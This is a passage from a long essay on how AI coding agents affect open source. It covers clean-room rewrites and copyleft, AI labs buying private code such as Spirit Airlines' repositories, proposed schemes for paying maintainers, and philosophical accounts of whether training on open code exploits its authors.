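A score below 5%, like chardet's, is stronger evidence, and the same calculation gives 90%. That figure assumes the person reported their first result. Identical instructions produced very different scores from run to run, so someone who wanted a low score could keep trying. If 11% of runs score below 5%, getting one would take nine attempts on average. At 18 minutes each, that is less than three hours' work before repairs. This is another reason Blanchard's transcripts matter, since they show how he got his result.

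The opposite claim, that a rewrite must be a copy, is just as hard to prove. Moumoula and colleagues searched rewrites for traces of the originals, such as the same outside packages and unusual pieces of text. They found many, but they also found many in programs they had written for the same tasks without using the original code.

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Launder-Bench*, used a procedure closer to a clean room. An agent turned each original program into a specification and tests, the researchers hid the source, and the agent built a new version. The best detection method they could apply to every case scored 0.66 at telling whether two programs had a common source, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The best of these methods at picking the source from 20 candidates ranked it first 22% of the time. Only about 1% of cases had a correct first-place match that was also closer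 than one would expect between unrelated programs for similar purposes. An author may therefore never find out that somebody has rewritten their code this way.

### What is left of copyleft

Copyleft terms cover only copies and derivatives, so if a rewrite is legally independent, the rewriter can sell it as a closed product and owes the original authors nothing. The Ninth Circuit's view that Copilot generates new works doesn't settle whether a rewrite is independent, because a new work can still be derivative.

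Developers who use permissive licences lose less, since a rewriter escapes only the duty to keep a notice. Cloudflare could always have copied Next.js, which is under the MIT licence. By contrast, a company that wanted to build a closed product on GPL code had to share its source, negotiate with the copyright holders or pay programmers to write a substitute. Writing a substitute used to be so expensive that many companies presumably complied instead. Mandel and colleagues argue similarly that the law in general lets people study and imitate products partly because doing so was slow and costly.

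*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls AI a "copyleft-laundering machine". Meeker is less alarmed, partly because she thinks copyleft was already in slow decline. She also argues that rewriting a project only to avoid its licence is usually a poor choice, because maintaining a separate version usually costs more than complying and few people may trust it. Agents can do some of that maintenance, which weakens the argument about cost. Cloudflare's agents now follow changes to Next.js every day. If the original project were copyleft, though, each time an agent read its new source, it would become harder to defend the claim that the rewrite was independent.

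Some supporters of free software may welcome the change, because agents can imitate closed programs too. PhotoCraft, an AI-built open version of Adobe Photoshop released in October 2026, matched the original on 146 of 170 test files after about two weeks, according to Mandel and colleagues, though its makers rated it only 25% to 35% ready for daily professional use. The free-software movement began by rewriting Unix, and Corbet remarks that the death of copyleft could serve the movement's deeper aim of ending copyright on software. But open programs are easier to imitate, because anyone can give an agent the full source of a GPL program, while someone imitating a hosted service has to work from its visible behavior.

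At least one project has responded by switching to a copyleft licence. Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on recent Apple computers, dropped the MIT licence for the GPL in November 2026 after noticing AI-assisted "license laundering", according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026). The GPL can't stop an independent rewrite, but if a rewrite turns out to be a derivative, the project can demand more than the restoration of a missing notice.

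### The argument that code was never the main asset

Hayden Bleasel argues that AI hasn't taken away what made open source valuable, because anyone could always copy the code for free. In his view, people chose open-source products because they could inspect and repair them, a community had formed around them, someone offered to host them, and the maintainers understood the problem. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun, a free tool for running JavaScript, although the company had no revenue and Anthropic could have copied the code. Bleasel concludes that Anthropic was paying for the people.

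The chardet dispute supports him. Several critics said they would hardly have minded if Blanchard had published the new version under another name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argued that chardet's value lay in its name and the twelve years of trust behind it. Blanchard kept the name so that existing users, who account for 130 million downloads a month, would get the faster version automatically. Replacing the code took five days, but under a new name he would have had to win those users over again.

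His argument is weaker for Vercel. Hosting was Vercel's main asset, and Cloudflare, a larger hosting company, built vinext to compete for it. Cloudflare can use each improvement to Next.js without paying for the work. But vinext still depends on Vercel to keep developing Next.js, as Bleasel notes, so Cloudflare would suffer too if Vercel could no longer afford to. The argument also doesn't help someone like Saidi, who had no hosting business and was already losing his community. Bleasel himself advises companies not to rely much longer on a licence to keep competitors away.

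## What code sells for, and how open-source developers could be paid

AI companies download open-source code without paying for it, but they have started to buy private code. In 2026 Google offered Android developers money for their apps' code, failed start-ups sold their repositories through a broker, and Google agreed to pay $10 million for a bankrupt airline's records, including software. Open-source developers can't earn money this way from code they have already published. Other schemes could pay them, but with most of these it is hard to decide how to divide the money.

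### Google's offer and the start-up sales

In June 2026 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI* reproduced an email Google had sent to some Android developers. One recipient's app had millions of downloads. Google wanted access to the code of current apps, abandoned prototypes and side projects. Developers would keep their intellectual property and could sell the same code to other buyers. Google didn't name a price or mention AI, though the email linked to a page about improving its AI products. TechRepublic's *Google Reportedly Wants Android App Code From Play Store Developers* (2026) warned that the offer might look less like easy money once developers read the licence.

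404 Media took the offer as a sign that Google couldn't build a good enough coding model from public code. That is possible, but the email also mentions "developing coding evals and benchmarks". A coding test is only fair if the model wasn't trained on the answers, and it was probably trained on most public code.

Failed start-ups have also sold their data. SimpleClosure, a company that helps businesses shut down, opened a marketplace in April 2026 where its clients can sell code, chat archives and emails. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, citing Forbes, put the typical price at $10,000 to $100,000 and the total at more than $1 million for almost 100 datasets. If the total was only a little over $1 million, the average was about $10,000 per dataset, and few sellers can have received close to $100,000.

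By October the marketplace had handled more than 150 deals, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article. One seller, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for the code of a crypto start-up and expected roughly $15,000 more for its workspace records. This sale is unusually informative because it priced the code separately, while most deals bundle code with other material. The captioning company cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of messages, emails and other records, according to a Forbes extract in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. The data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of another start-up, Warmly, but its founder refused, according to the Chinese business paper 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026).

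The programmers who wrote the code seldom benefit from its sale. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, the proceeds usually go to senior creditors and investors before employees.

### Spirit Airlines

Spirit, an American budget airline, stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won the auction for Spirit's corporate data with a $10 million bid, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). TechSpot reported that Google had opened at $5 million and that Mercor bid $7.5 million. The package includes 516 repositories with about 30 million lines of code that Spirit had developed, according to Airways, along with the commit histories, pull requests, review discussions, bug reports and test records.

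On 17 November, a bankruptcy judge approved the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google. Smalley (2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*) reported that the flight attendants' union had dropped its objection after Google agreed to leave out health and disciplinary records and let an independent assessor check that the data no longer identified anyone.

If Google had paid only for the code, the price would be about 33 cents a line. The real figure must be lower, because the sale also included about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, which may have been the main attraction. In *Why Google Bid $10 Million for a Failed Airline’s Data*, Perrigo (2026) linked the deal to AI companies' ambition to automate white-collar work. An agent that does office work has more to learn from emails than from a booking website's source code.

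### Why buyers pay for private history

The simplest reason is that the owner of a private repository can refuse to hand it over. Anyone can download a public one, so a company doesn't need to buy it, however useful it is.

Buyers prefer to talk about what the records contain. Labelbox, which buys old codebases for AI training, describes them as production systems shaped by real customers and constraints. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) argues that a finished public library shows what working software looks like, while a repository with its full history also shows the false starts, the reverted changes and the bugs that reviewers noticed.

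This history is useful for training agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, because each well-documented fix can become an exercise that a computer can mark. Suppose a programmer fixed a bug and added a test for it. A company can restore the code to its state before the fix, give the agent the original bug report and reward the agent if its own fix passes the test.

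But open-source projects also have histories of this kind, and theirs are already public. SWE-bench, the test Koren and colleagues use to trace the progress of coding models, consists of real issues from GitHub repositories. The Linux kernel's developers have argued about changes on open mailing lists for decades. Private records mostly add the business around the code, such as a customer's complaint or a chat in which two engineers work out why a server failed. They also add material that no model has seen, which matters for testing.

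It is uncertain how much any of this data improves a model, so the prices reflect the gains buyers hope for. No company has published a comparison between training on real workplace records and training on the alternatives, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*.

### What these prices say about public code

Nobody would pay Miskell's $25,000 for every open-source project, so it can't be treated as the going rate for a codebase. Applying it to the 392,828 JavaScript projects that other projects depend on would give nearly $10 billion, but this would be much the same mistake as treating $8.8 trillion as the value that AI companies owe to contributors.

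A buyer pays for what one more codebase adds to the data it already has. A single open-source package probably adds close to nothing, since a model trained on millions of other repositories would perform almost as well without it. All open-source code together would add an enormous amount, since a company without any would struggle to train a coding model at all. Prices from private sales don't measure either value. The sellers are also in a weak position, since a founder who is closing a company has no other use for the code and may accept almost any offer.

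Some terms of the trade would also make little sense in open source. Labelbox promises sellers "no public attribution", which suits a founder who wants to keep a failure private, but an open-source developer who wants a reputation needs public credit.

Maintainers can still sell what the public doesn't have, as SQLite does with its private tests and tldraw does with commercial licences. They need another way to be paid for code that everyone can already use.

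### Who could pay, and for what

Organisations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as staff time. At most about $43 million of that went directly to maintainers in cash, by Carter and Woodward's figures. Proposals to pay maintainers more differ in where the money comes from and how the payer divides it.

| Scheme | Who pays | What decides each share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | AI platforms, out of subscriptions | How much their agents use each package |
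| Payment by influence | AI companies | How much each author's code affected the output |
| Donations and free tools | AI companies | The donor's choice |
| Pledges | Any company that employs programmers | The company's choice, usually among packages it uses |
| Public funds | Taxpayers | An agency's assessment |
| Levies | AI companies, because the law requires it | A collecting body's rules |
| Paid licences | Companies that train on the code or use it | The price each developer sets |

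### Sharing revenue by package use

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify model" in which AI platforms would share subscription revenue with maintainers, named after the music service that pays artists according to plays. They point out that platforms already record tokens, tool calls and package downloads, so much of what is needed to measure usage exists.

Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for a coding agent and the platform sets aside $1 of it for open-source maintainers. If the customer's application contains 200 packages, each earns half a cent. At that rate, a package used in 1,000,000 customers' applications would earn its maintainer $5,000 a month, and a package used in 1,000 would earn $5.

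The platform would need a rule for indirect packages, the ones that other packages install. Agents choose only a few packages by name, so paying only for those would miss the small components they depend on, which often have no sponsor and nothing to sell. Dividing the money among all installed packages would reach these components, but it would also pay a ten-line package as much as a database driver unless somebody sets weights.

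Payment by use also rewards people for faking use. The tea protocol promised developers cryptocurrency tokens according to how much other software relied on their packages. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported that people had published more than 150,000 packages on npm to collect the tokens. Many of these packages listed one another as dependencies. A platform could reduce such fraud by counting only packages in its paying customers' projects. Someone could still buy a subscription and install their own package, but they would rarely profit if maintainers received only a small part of the fee.

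A harder problem is that the platform controls the agent. If the platform has to pay for every package the agent installs, it has a reason to make the agent write a short function itself instead of installing one. The maintainer would then earn nothing, even if the model learned to write the function from that maintainer's package. This could be the usual outcome for small packages, since they are the easiest to replace with generated code.

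The scheme would also have to be generous. In Koren and colleagues' model, at 70% AI use, AI-mediated users must bring maintainers 84% as much as direct users do to keep the number of new projects from falling. If half of maintainers' rewards came from sources that don't depend on how people use the code, such as wages and grants, the figure would drop to about 68%.

### Dividing $100 million

Suppose AI companies paid $100 million a year into a fund for the 392,828 JavaScript projects that others depend on. No such fund exists, but an even split would give each project about $255 a year.

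Splitting the money by use would give more to popular projects. How much more depends on how unequal use is. Popularity on GitHub roughly follows a power law, in which the number of projects with more than x users falls in proportion to

x^(−a).

A smaller exponent, a, means more inequality. The top fraction p of projects then receives a share of

p^(1 − 1/a),

and the median project, with half of the projects above it and half below, receives

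2^(1/a) × (a − 1)/a

times the average payment. Koren and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.08 across all starred repositories and about 2 among the most popular 5% to 10%.

| Rule | Share of the top 1% | Average payment in the top 1% | Median project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1% | $255 | $255 |
| By use, exponent 2 | 10% | about $2,500 | $180 |
| By use, exponent 1.08 | 71% | about $18,100 | $36 |

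These exponents come from GitHub stars. Dependencies could be more or less concentrated than stars, because millions of applications can use a package that few people have bookmarked. The formulas also assume an unlimited number of projects. In a typical set of 392,828 projects with an exponent of 1.08, the top 1% would receive roughly 55% of the money and the median project about $55.

No version of the split pays most maintainers enough to change how they spend their week. The even split also gives people a reason to break one package into ten and collect ten payments. Payment by use better supports the software that most people rely on, but it can send money to projects that don't need it. A popular package maintained by a large company's staff might receive more than a less popular one whose only volunteer is about to give up. If the fund exists to keep software maintained, need is as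 relevant as use, and installation counts don't measure need.

Paying only sums above a set minimum would save the cost of sending hundreds of thousands of tiny payments. Spotify has done something like this since 2024, paying nothing for recordings with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year. But some of the smallest open-source projects are essential to others.

### Paying by influence on the output

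Paying developers by package use leaves out those whose code the model learned from but nobody installs as a package, such as the code in finished applications, tutorials and small scripts. A more complete scheme would pay developers according to how much their code influenced what the model writes. Researchers call measuring this influence "training-data attribution".

The influence of a file z on an output y has a clear definition, namely how much less likely the output would be if the company had trained the model without that file:

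log p(y | trained on everything) − log p(y | trained on everything except z).

Measuring this directly would mean training a new model for every file. Researchers therefore estimate it with influence functions, a method from statistics. The usual formula is

influence ≈ ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the model's error, ∇L is the direction in which a change to the weights would alter that error fastest, and H describes how that direction itself changes as the weights change. A file has a large positive influence if learning from it pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the output more likely.

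For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did so for models with up to 52 billion weights. They could identify passages that influenced particular outputs, including programming answers, but the influence was usually spread over many passages. In larger models, the influential passages tended to share ideas with the output but less of its wording. A payment based on these estimates would depend on the choice of approximation. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Samyadeep Basu, Philip Pope and Soheil Feizi found that the estimates for deep networks can be quite inaccurate and vary with details of how the network was built and trained.

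Even perfect measurements of influence wouldn't settle who should get the money. Suppose 500 repositories contain the same date-handling routine. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so by the definition above each has an influence of about zero, although the model might not know the routine without them. Economists address this with the Shapley value, which is each author's average contribution over every order in which the authors could have joined the dataset. It would give all 500 copies equal shares, though 499 belong to people who copied the routine. Calculating it exactly also requires training a model for every possible group of authors, which means more than a million models for 20 authors.

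Influence can also be negative. A file full of outdated code may make a correct answer less likely, and anyone designing a payment scheme would have to decide whether the file's author gets nothing or loses money earned elsewhere.

The tools in practical use, such as Copilot's code referencing, solve the easier problem of finding matching passages. BigCode released a similar search tool with StarCoder, and in 2025 the Allen Institute for AI introduced OLMoTrace, which within seconds finds exact matches between a model's answer and trillions of tokens of training text. A match shows a user where else the passage appears, and could support payment or credit for copied code. It doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that source, and most output has no long match.

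Influence scores are also harder to check than package lists. An application's owner, an auditor or the maintainer's representative can read the application's package list and repeat the count. Checking an influence score requires the model's weights and complete training data, which most AI companies keep private, so developers would have to trust the calculation of the company that owes them money.

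### Donations, free tools and pledges

AI companies have given some money to open source, but no formula sets the amounts. In January 2026, Anthropic promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security. In March, a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Linux Foundation $12.5 million for open-source security work. That was only a quarter more than Google alone later bid for one airline's records.

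Other gifts take the form of free access to AI products. In April 2025 OpenAI set up a $1 million fund for open-source projects, paid in credits for its own models. In February 2026 Anthropic offered maintainers of large projects six months of a subscription that normally costs $200 a month. At list price this is worth $1,200, more than four times the even share of the $100 million fund, though it probably costs Anthropic much less to provide. The subscription can save a maintainer a lot of work, but it isn't income, and a maintainer who comes to rely on it has to start paying in the seventh month.

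Donations are quick and need no agreement about who deserves what, but they go mainly to projects that people notice. Tailwind found sponsors only after its layoffs became news, and a programme that requires thousands of GitHub stars will miss many packages that run unnoticed inside other software. Donors can also stop at any time, which makes it hard for a foundation to hire permanent staff.

Pledges are meant to make giving more regular. Sentry launched the Open Source Pledge in 2024, with Chad Whitacre leading the work. Companies that join promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Each company chooses whom to pay and publishes what it paid, and only social pressure holds it to the promise. Firms that don't join get the same software, so free riding continues.

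Coding agents cause another problem for the pledge because the payment depends on how many developers a company employs. A company that replaces 40 of those 50 developers with agents would owe $20,000 instead of $100,000, even though its products might contain more open-source packages than before. A pledge based on revenue or software spending would be less affected.

### Public funds and levies

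Taxes are the usual remedy for free riding because everyone has to contribute. Germany has funded open source this way since 2022 through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays developers for specified maintenance and security work. It commissioned about €1 million of work on the GNOME desktop in 2023 and €686,400 on the FreeBSD operating system in 2024.

An agency of this kind can fund a dull, essential component that no company has thought to sponsor. Its payments also don't depend on whether people or agents use the code, which is the property that matters most in Koren and colleagues' model. But somebody has to judge which components matter, and developers have to write proposals and account for the money. This administrative work suits an organised project better than a person working alone. Budgets also depend on politics, and one country's taxpayers end up paying to maintain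 software for the whole world, which may be why so few governments have copied Germany.

A levy would raise the money from AI companies. Germany introduced one on recording equipment in the 1960s to compensate authors for private copying, which the law permitted and nobody could police. A levy for AI training likewise wouldn't require proof that a company copied a particular work, and it could apply even if courts decide that training is fair use. A 1% levy on $10 billion of AI company revenue would raise the $100 million in the example above.

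The difficulty is in distributing the levy once it has been collected. Collecting societies for music have members, catalogues and decades of rules for dividing income. Most open-source contributors belong to nothing comparable, and many use pseudonyms. They would also compete for a share of the levy with novelists, newspapers and photographers, all of whom have better lobbyists. A sensible compromise would be to put the software share into a public fund for maintenance instead of compensating individuals. This would help sustain the supply of open-source software, but it would not pay developers for their past work.

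### Licences that charge

A developer could also publish code under a licence that requires AI companies to pay. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, has proposed a "post-open" licence under which large companies would pay about 1% of their revenue for access to a collection of software, with the money going to its developers. A collective licence would save companies from negotiating with thousands of people and give the developers more bargaining power than any of them has alone.

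Such licences don't apply to versions already released under the MIT licence, and a ruling that training is fair use would let AI companies ignore them when training. An agent can also choose a free package that does the same job, or write a replacement. Charging is realistic mostly for software that is hard to replace, and for services that run on the developer's own servers.

Package registries could charge large automated users, and these fees would be much easier to enforce than a clause in a licence because registries can slow down or refuse a download. In September 2025 the organisations behind several registries, including Python's and Rust's, published a joint statement asking heavy commercial users to share the costs. Fees would pay for the registries' servers and staff, however, and authors would receive none of the money unless the registries chose to pass some on.

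### Does payment drive out volunteers?

Economists and psychologists have long worried that paying people can weaken the motives that made them volunteer, an effect called crowding out. The social scientist Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would reduce donations by turning a generous act into a sale.

Small payments seem the riskiest. For *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent Israeli school students door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid students collected about 239 shekels on average. Students who received 1% of the takings collected 154, and those who received 10% collected 219. One explanation is that a tiny payment made them see the work as a badly paid job. The median maintainer's $36 a year might have a similar effect, although no one would be asking for more work in return.

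In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments and concluded that rewards promised in advance reduced people's later interest in enjoyable tasks. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who had reviewed many of the same experiments five years earlier, thought this happened only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. Most of the experiments measured whether people carried on with a puzzle for a few minutes after the reward stopped, so they are more relevant to a donation that ends after a year than to a permanent salary.

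Payment looks more effective in studies outside the laboratory. In a 2013 article in *Science*, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of rewards for giving blood, Titmuss's own example, and found that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations. Most of the rewards were things like gift cards and days off.

In a 2006 study, Jeffrey Roberts, Il-Horn Hann and Sandra Slaughter followed contributors to open-source Apache projects and found no sign that outside rewards reduced their enjoyment. Paid developers were more interested in status and less interested in using the software themselves. A later review by Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggests much the same. Neither study assigned payment at random, so developers who would have resented being paid could have avoided paid work.

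Paying some open-source developers can anger those who are not paid. In 2006 some members of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, raised money so that two release managers could each work full time for a month. Other volunteers objected that this created two classes of contributor, and some cut back their own work in protest. The release was planned for December but came out the following April. The payments may not have caused the delay, since Debian had often been late before.

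Debian's dispute suggests that who gets paid can matter as much as the amount. Paying for work that few people want to do, such as sorting security reports, is less likely to cause resentment than paying two people for a job that others have been doing for free. Letting people give the money away may also help. In a 2008 study by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, 52% of Swedish women agreed to become blood donors when offered no payment, 30% when offered a small fee, and 53% when they could pass the fee on to a charity. A payment scheme could likewise let maintainers direct their share to the project or to another one that needs it more.

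## Is it exploitation? The moral arguments tested against the cases

A scheme that pays maintainers can be worth having even if nobody has treated them badly. Many critics say that AI companies exploit open-source volunteers, and whether they are right depends on what counts as exploitation.

To exploit someone, in the moral sense, is to take unfair advantage of them. Alan Wertheimer's 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation* lists sixteen definitions that fit this description. They differ on whether the victim must end up worse off and whether the victim must have had no real choice.

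The main accounts can be tested on Ines, an invented programmer who resembles many real ones. In 2015 she released, under the MIT licence, a date-handling library she had written in her spare time. She now has a well-paid programming job and pays $20 a month for a coding agent, which she uses every day. One day the agent solves a problem with an unusual method that she worked out for her library. It copies none of her lines, so the licence doesn't require a notice, and the agent doesn't mention her.

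### Was the price unfair?

On Wertheimer's account, people can be exploited by a deal they agree to and gain from. In his main example, a hardware shop raises the price of a shovel from $15 to $30 during a snowstorm, and a customer who would have paid even more buys one. The customer is better off than without a shovel, but the shop may still have exploited them, because the fair comparison is with buying the shovel for $15.

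The fair price is hard to find. Comparing the two sides' gains doesn't work, as Wertheimer points out, because a surgeon who overcharges for a life-saving operation still gains much less than the patient. If the agent is worth $200 a month to Ines, she gains $180 a month. The company gains almost nothing from her library, since its model would work about as well without it, so by that measure Ines would be exploiting the company.

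Wertheimer tentatively defines a fair price as the one both sides would have reached in a competitive market with good information. In that market, hundreds of people with similar date libraries would compete to license them to AI companies. Each could supply a copy at no cost, so the price would fall to nearly zero. Ines received nothing, which is close to the fair price by this test.

That result is uncomfortable because the authors together supplied something the companies could hardly have done without. The economist Joan Robinson's 1933 definition of exploitation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, last revised 2022), has the same difficulty. Under her definition, a worker is exploited if the wage is below what that worker adds to output. The entry objects that early hires usually add more than later ones who do identical work. Similar libraries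 in a training set raise the same problem.

Paying every author the average contribution would avoid this, but it would also mean that nearly all of them were underpaid, including those whose code was useless. So the verdict on Ines depends on whether we price libraries one at a time or all together. A union of authors could have demanded a large sum, but a union is not a competitive market. Kuyumcuoğlu writes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds Wertheimer's test conservative. Her complaint seems reasonable here, since the test excludes the collective bargaining that might have helped.

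### Did someone take unpaid labour?

Karl Marx thought that the working day had two parts. If a labourer works twelve hours and the goods that the wage buys took six hours to produce, the other six hours are unpaid and produce surplus value for the employer. Marx measured the rate of exploitation as

S / V,

where S is the surplus value and V is the value of the wages, so here it is 100%. The labourer accepts because people who own no factory or tools must work for someone who does.

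Ines received no wage, so V is zero and the formula has no result. More importantly, nobody forced her to write the library. She owned the laptop she wrote it on, and no AI company employed her. Marx's account better fits employees such as the programmers at failed start-ups, who seldom benefited when the start-ups sold their code to AI companies. His account also relies on the theory that labour determines value, which economists have largely given up, although some philosophers think the charge of exploitation can survive without it.

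The economist John Roemer tried to defend the charge of exploitation by basing it on property instead of work. In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?*, Roemer (1985) proposed that exploitation results from an unjust distribution of a society's productive assets. He had already devised a test in which a group hypothetically leaves society with an equal share per person of everything that people can own and transfer. If the group would be better off and everyone else worse off, the others exploit the group, provided that they also dominate it.

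If open-source developers left with only their own code and skills, Ines would lose her agent and probably regret leaving. If they also took their share of the world's data centres and models, they would probably do well. The answer therefore depends on whether it is unjust for a few companies to own most of those data centres and models, and Roemer accepts that the justice of ownership becomes the main question.

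The test is also harder to apply to code than to land or machines, because the departing developers would leave copies of everything they had already published. The companies would lose only the developers' future work. How much that would hurt the companies depends on how much new human code the models still need.

### Did anyone use power over her?

Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, thinks exploitation occurs when someone uses another person's dependence on them, based on who owns what, to take the fruits of that person's labour. He illustrates this dependence with people trapped at different depths in a pit, where mudslides hit the lowest hardest. One person near the top has a rope, so those below depend on whether that person chooses to throw it. Exploitation needn't be intentional. He thinks an unfair exchange is the wrong thing to look for, and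 an unequal exchange alone isn't enough, because every gift is one.

In 2015 Ines didn't need anything from the companies that later trained on her library. They took advantage of her generosity, not of any dependence on them, so under Vrousalis's account the training wasn't exploitation.

A developer who now relies on a coding agent may be exploited. Her employer may expect the speed that an agent makes possible, and only a few companies may sell one good enough. If the seller also trains on what she types, as GitHub does with Copilot users by default, she does unpaid work for a company she can't easily leave. The argument that she is exploited would be weaker if she could opt out, as Copilot users can, or switch to a model that runs on her own computer.

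Richard Arneson objected that using someone's need isn't wrong when the terms are fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sandwich seller who profits from a hungry customer. If $20 is a fair price for the agent and the training terms are reasonable, Arneson would say Ines has nothing to complain about. Vrousalis replies in his later book, *Exploitation as Domination*, that the basic complaint is about "who serves whom and why", not fairness.

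### Did the companies fail to respect her?

Sample's account starts from what we owe people as people. According to the encyclopedia, she thinks we fail to respect someone if we neglect what they need for a decent life, take advantage of an injustice they have suffered, or trade in a part of them that nobody should treat as merchandise. Ines earns a good salary and hasn't suffered any obvious injustice, and her date library isn't part of her in the way a kidney is. Sample would probably not count her as exploited either.

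The answer changes if Ines is poor. Suppose she still maintains the library, can barely pay her rent, and knows that coding agents install her package a million times a week. A profitable company that relies on her work and ignores her situation seems to treat her as a mere resource. But it is hard to say how much the company should do. In the encyclopedia's example, someone buys one apple from a poor stallholder, and the question is whether the buyer must pay enough to feed the seller for a day. Thousands of other firms use Ines's package too, and Sample's account doesn't include a way to divide her rent among them.

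People seem to combine several of these ideas when they call something exploitation. Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* describes a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as an unjust use of power to get unequal outcomes. Ines's outcome is certainly unequal, but a use of power is much harder to find in her case.

Benjamin Ferguson adds that exploiters must believe their gains wrong the other person, or be negligent in failing to believe it. AI companies have known about the complaint since at least the Copilot lawsuit of 2022. But they can know that people object without having good reason to think the objection is right, and on the accounts above they could honestly conclude that they had not wronged someone like Ines.

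### The case for the companies

The most natural defence is that Ines agreed, since she chose a licence that allows almost any use. Wertheimer himself says it would be odd to accuse a hospital of exploiting its volunteers just because it doesn't pay them. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* goes further, arguing that people in many standard cases of exploitation give valid consent, and that if valid consent makes an act permissible, those cases aren't wrong.

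Critics can reply that the customer in the snowstorm consented too, but that customer needed a shovel that day, while Ines was under no pressure to publish anything. A better reply is that her consent came with a condition about notices, and that she gave it before anyone sold coding agents. The condition matters when a model copies her lines, which it didn't do here. The timing is a weaker objection, since a permissive licence doesn't restrict what the code is used for. The defence largely succeeds for Ines, but it is much weaker against someone who published code with no licence.

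No company had a duty to train on Ines's library, and she would have been no better off if they had all ignored it, so it seems strange that using it could be worse than ignoring it. Philosophers call the idea that dealing with someone can't be worse than leaving them alone the non-worseness claim, and they limit it to dealings that both sides agree to and gain from, with no harm to outsiders. Most who write on exploitation doubt the claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One reason is that, as in the snowstorm, there was a third option, which was to use the library and also give its author something, even if only a mention. The limit on harm to outsiders may not be met either, for instance when people stop visiting the documentation that pays for a project.

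Companies can also say they took nothing away, since Ines still has her library. Wertheimer discusses an example from Joel Feinberg in which a driver in thick fog follows the taillights of the car ahead. The second driver benefits without paying, and the first loses nothing. Training on a library the author wrote for fun is quite like this. The comparison fits Tailwind less well, because AI companies could use its work to compete for its customers, who could ask a model to design templates instead of buying them.

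Developers also benefit from AI agents. Ines gains $180 a month in the example, and she would presumably not give up the agent to have her library removed from its training data. But she gets this benefit as a customer. A programmer who never published any code pays the same $20 and may gain just as much, so the gain can't be a reward for contributing. However, Ines has used other people's packages for years without paying their authors, so if free use of published code is exploitation, she has exploited them too.

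Another defence compares models with students. Human programmers have always learned from open code without paying for it, and the investment firm a16z, in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, warns that restricting access to data for AI would narrow the freedom to learn. The firm has a financial interest in the question because it invests in AI companies, but its argument still needs a reply. Saying that models learn on a bigger scale isn't enough, because Ines would have been delighted if a million students had studied her library.

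Some students who learn from a project's code later report bugs or join the project, a few become maintainers, and others remember who taught them. The project gets nothing back from a model trained on its code unless the model's owner arranges it. This difference suggests that people who shared code relied on learners giving something back. That is an argument about reciprocity, and it doesn't show that learning from code is wrong.

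Finally, firms took more than they gave long before AI. A talk reported by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, described "asymmetry" as a recurring pattern in open source. Under dual licensing, for example, everyone receives the code under the GPL, but one company may also sell it under a closed licence, often because contributors signed agreements that gave it extra rights. The pattern's age doesn't make it any fairer, so it doesn't excuse AI companies. But anyone who accuses them only of profiting from unpaid work should also accuse cloud providers, phone makers and most other large businesses. AI adds a further problem, because the user may never see the project's name.

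### Credit as a kind of pay

Many developers who didn't expect money did expect to be known for their work. They often describe open source as a gift economy, in which people give things away without agreeing on a price and receive standing, goodwill or later help. Signal v. Noise's *Open source beyond the market* (2019), the text of a talk to programmers, draws on the anthropologist David Graeber, who thought that before there was money, neighbours mostly kept a loose record of favours and debts, rather than bartering as the usual story has it. People can keep such a record only if they know who gave what.

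Justine Tunney left a job at Google in 2018 to write open-source software. In *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship*, Tunney (2024) wrote that "what I get paid in, is respect" from people who see the name at the top of each file. That respect had also made it easier to earn a living. Tunney found this credit missing when asking Anthropic's Claude what code Justine Tunney had written. Claude could not say, but it described Tunney as a political activist because of a protest on Wall Street 13 years earlier.

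Tunney suspected that companies remove authors' names from training data to protect privacy. The suspicion is plausible, because the training version of The Stack replaces names and email addresses with placeholders, but that doesn't show what Anthropic did. Even without a filter, a model can fail to recall an author whose name appeared too rarely in its training data. And a test of one model in 2024 is weak evidence about an agent that can search the web.

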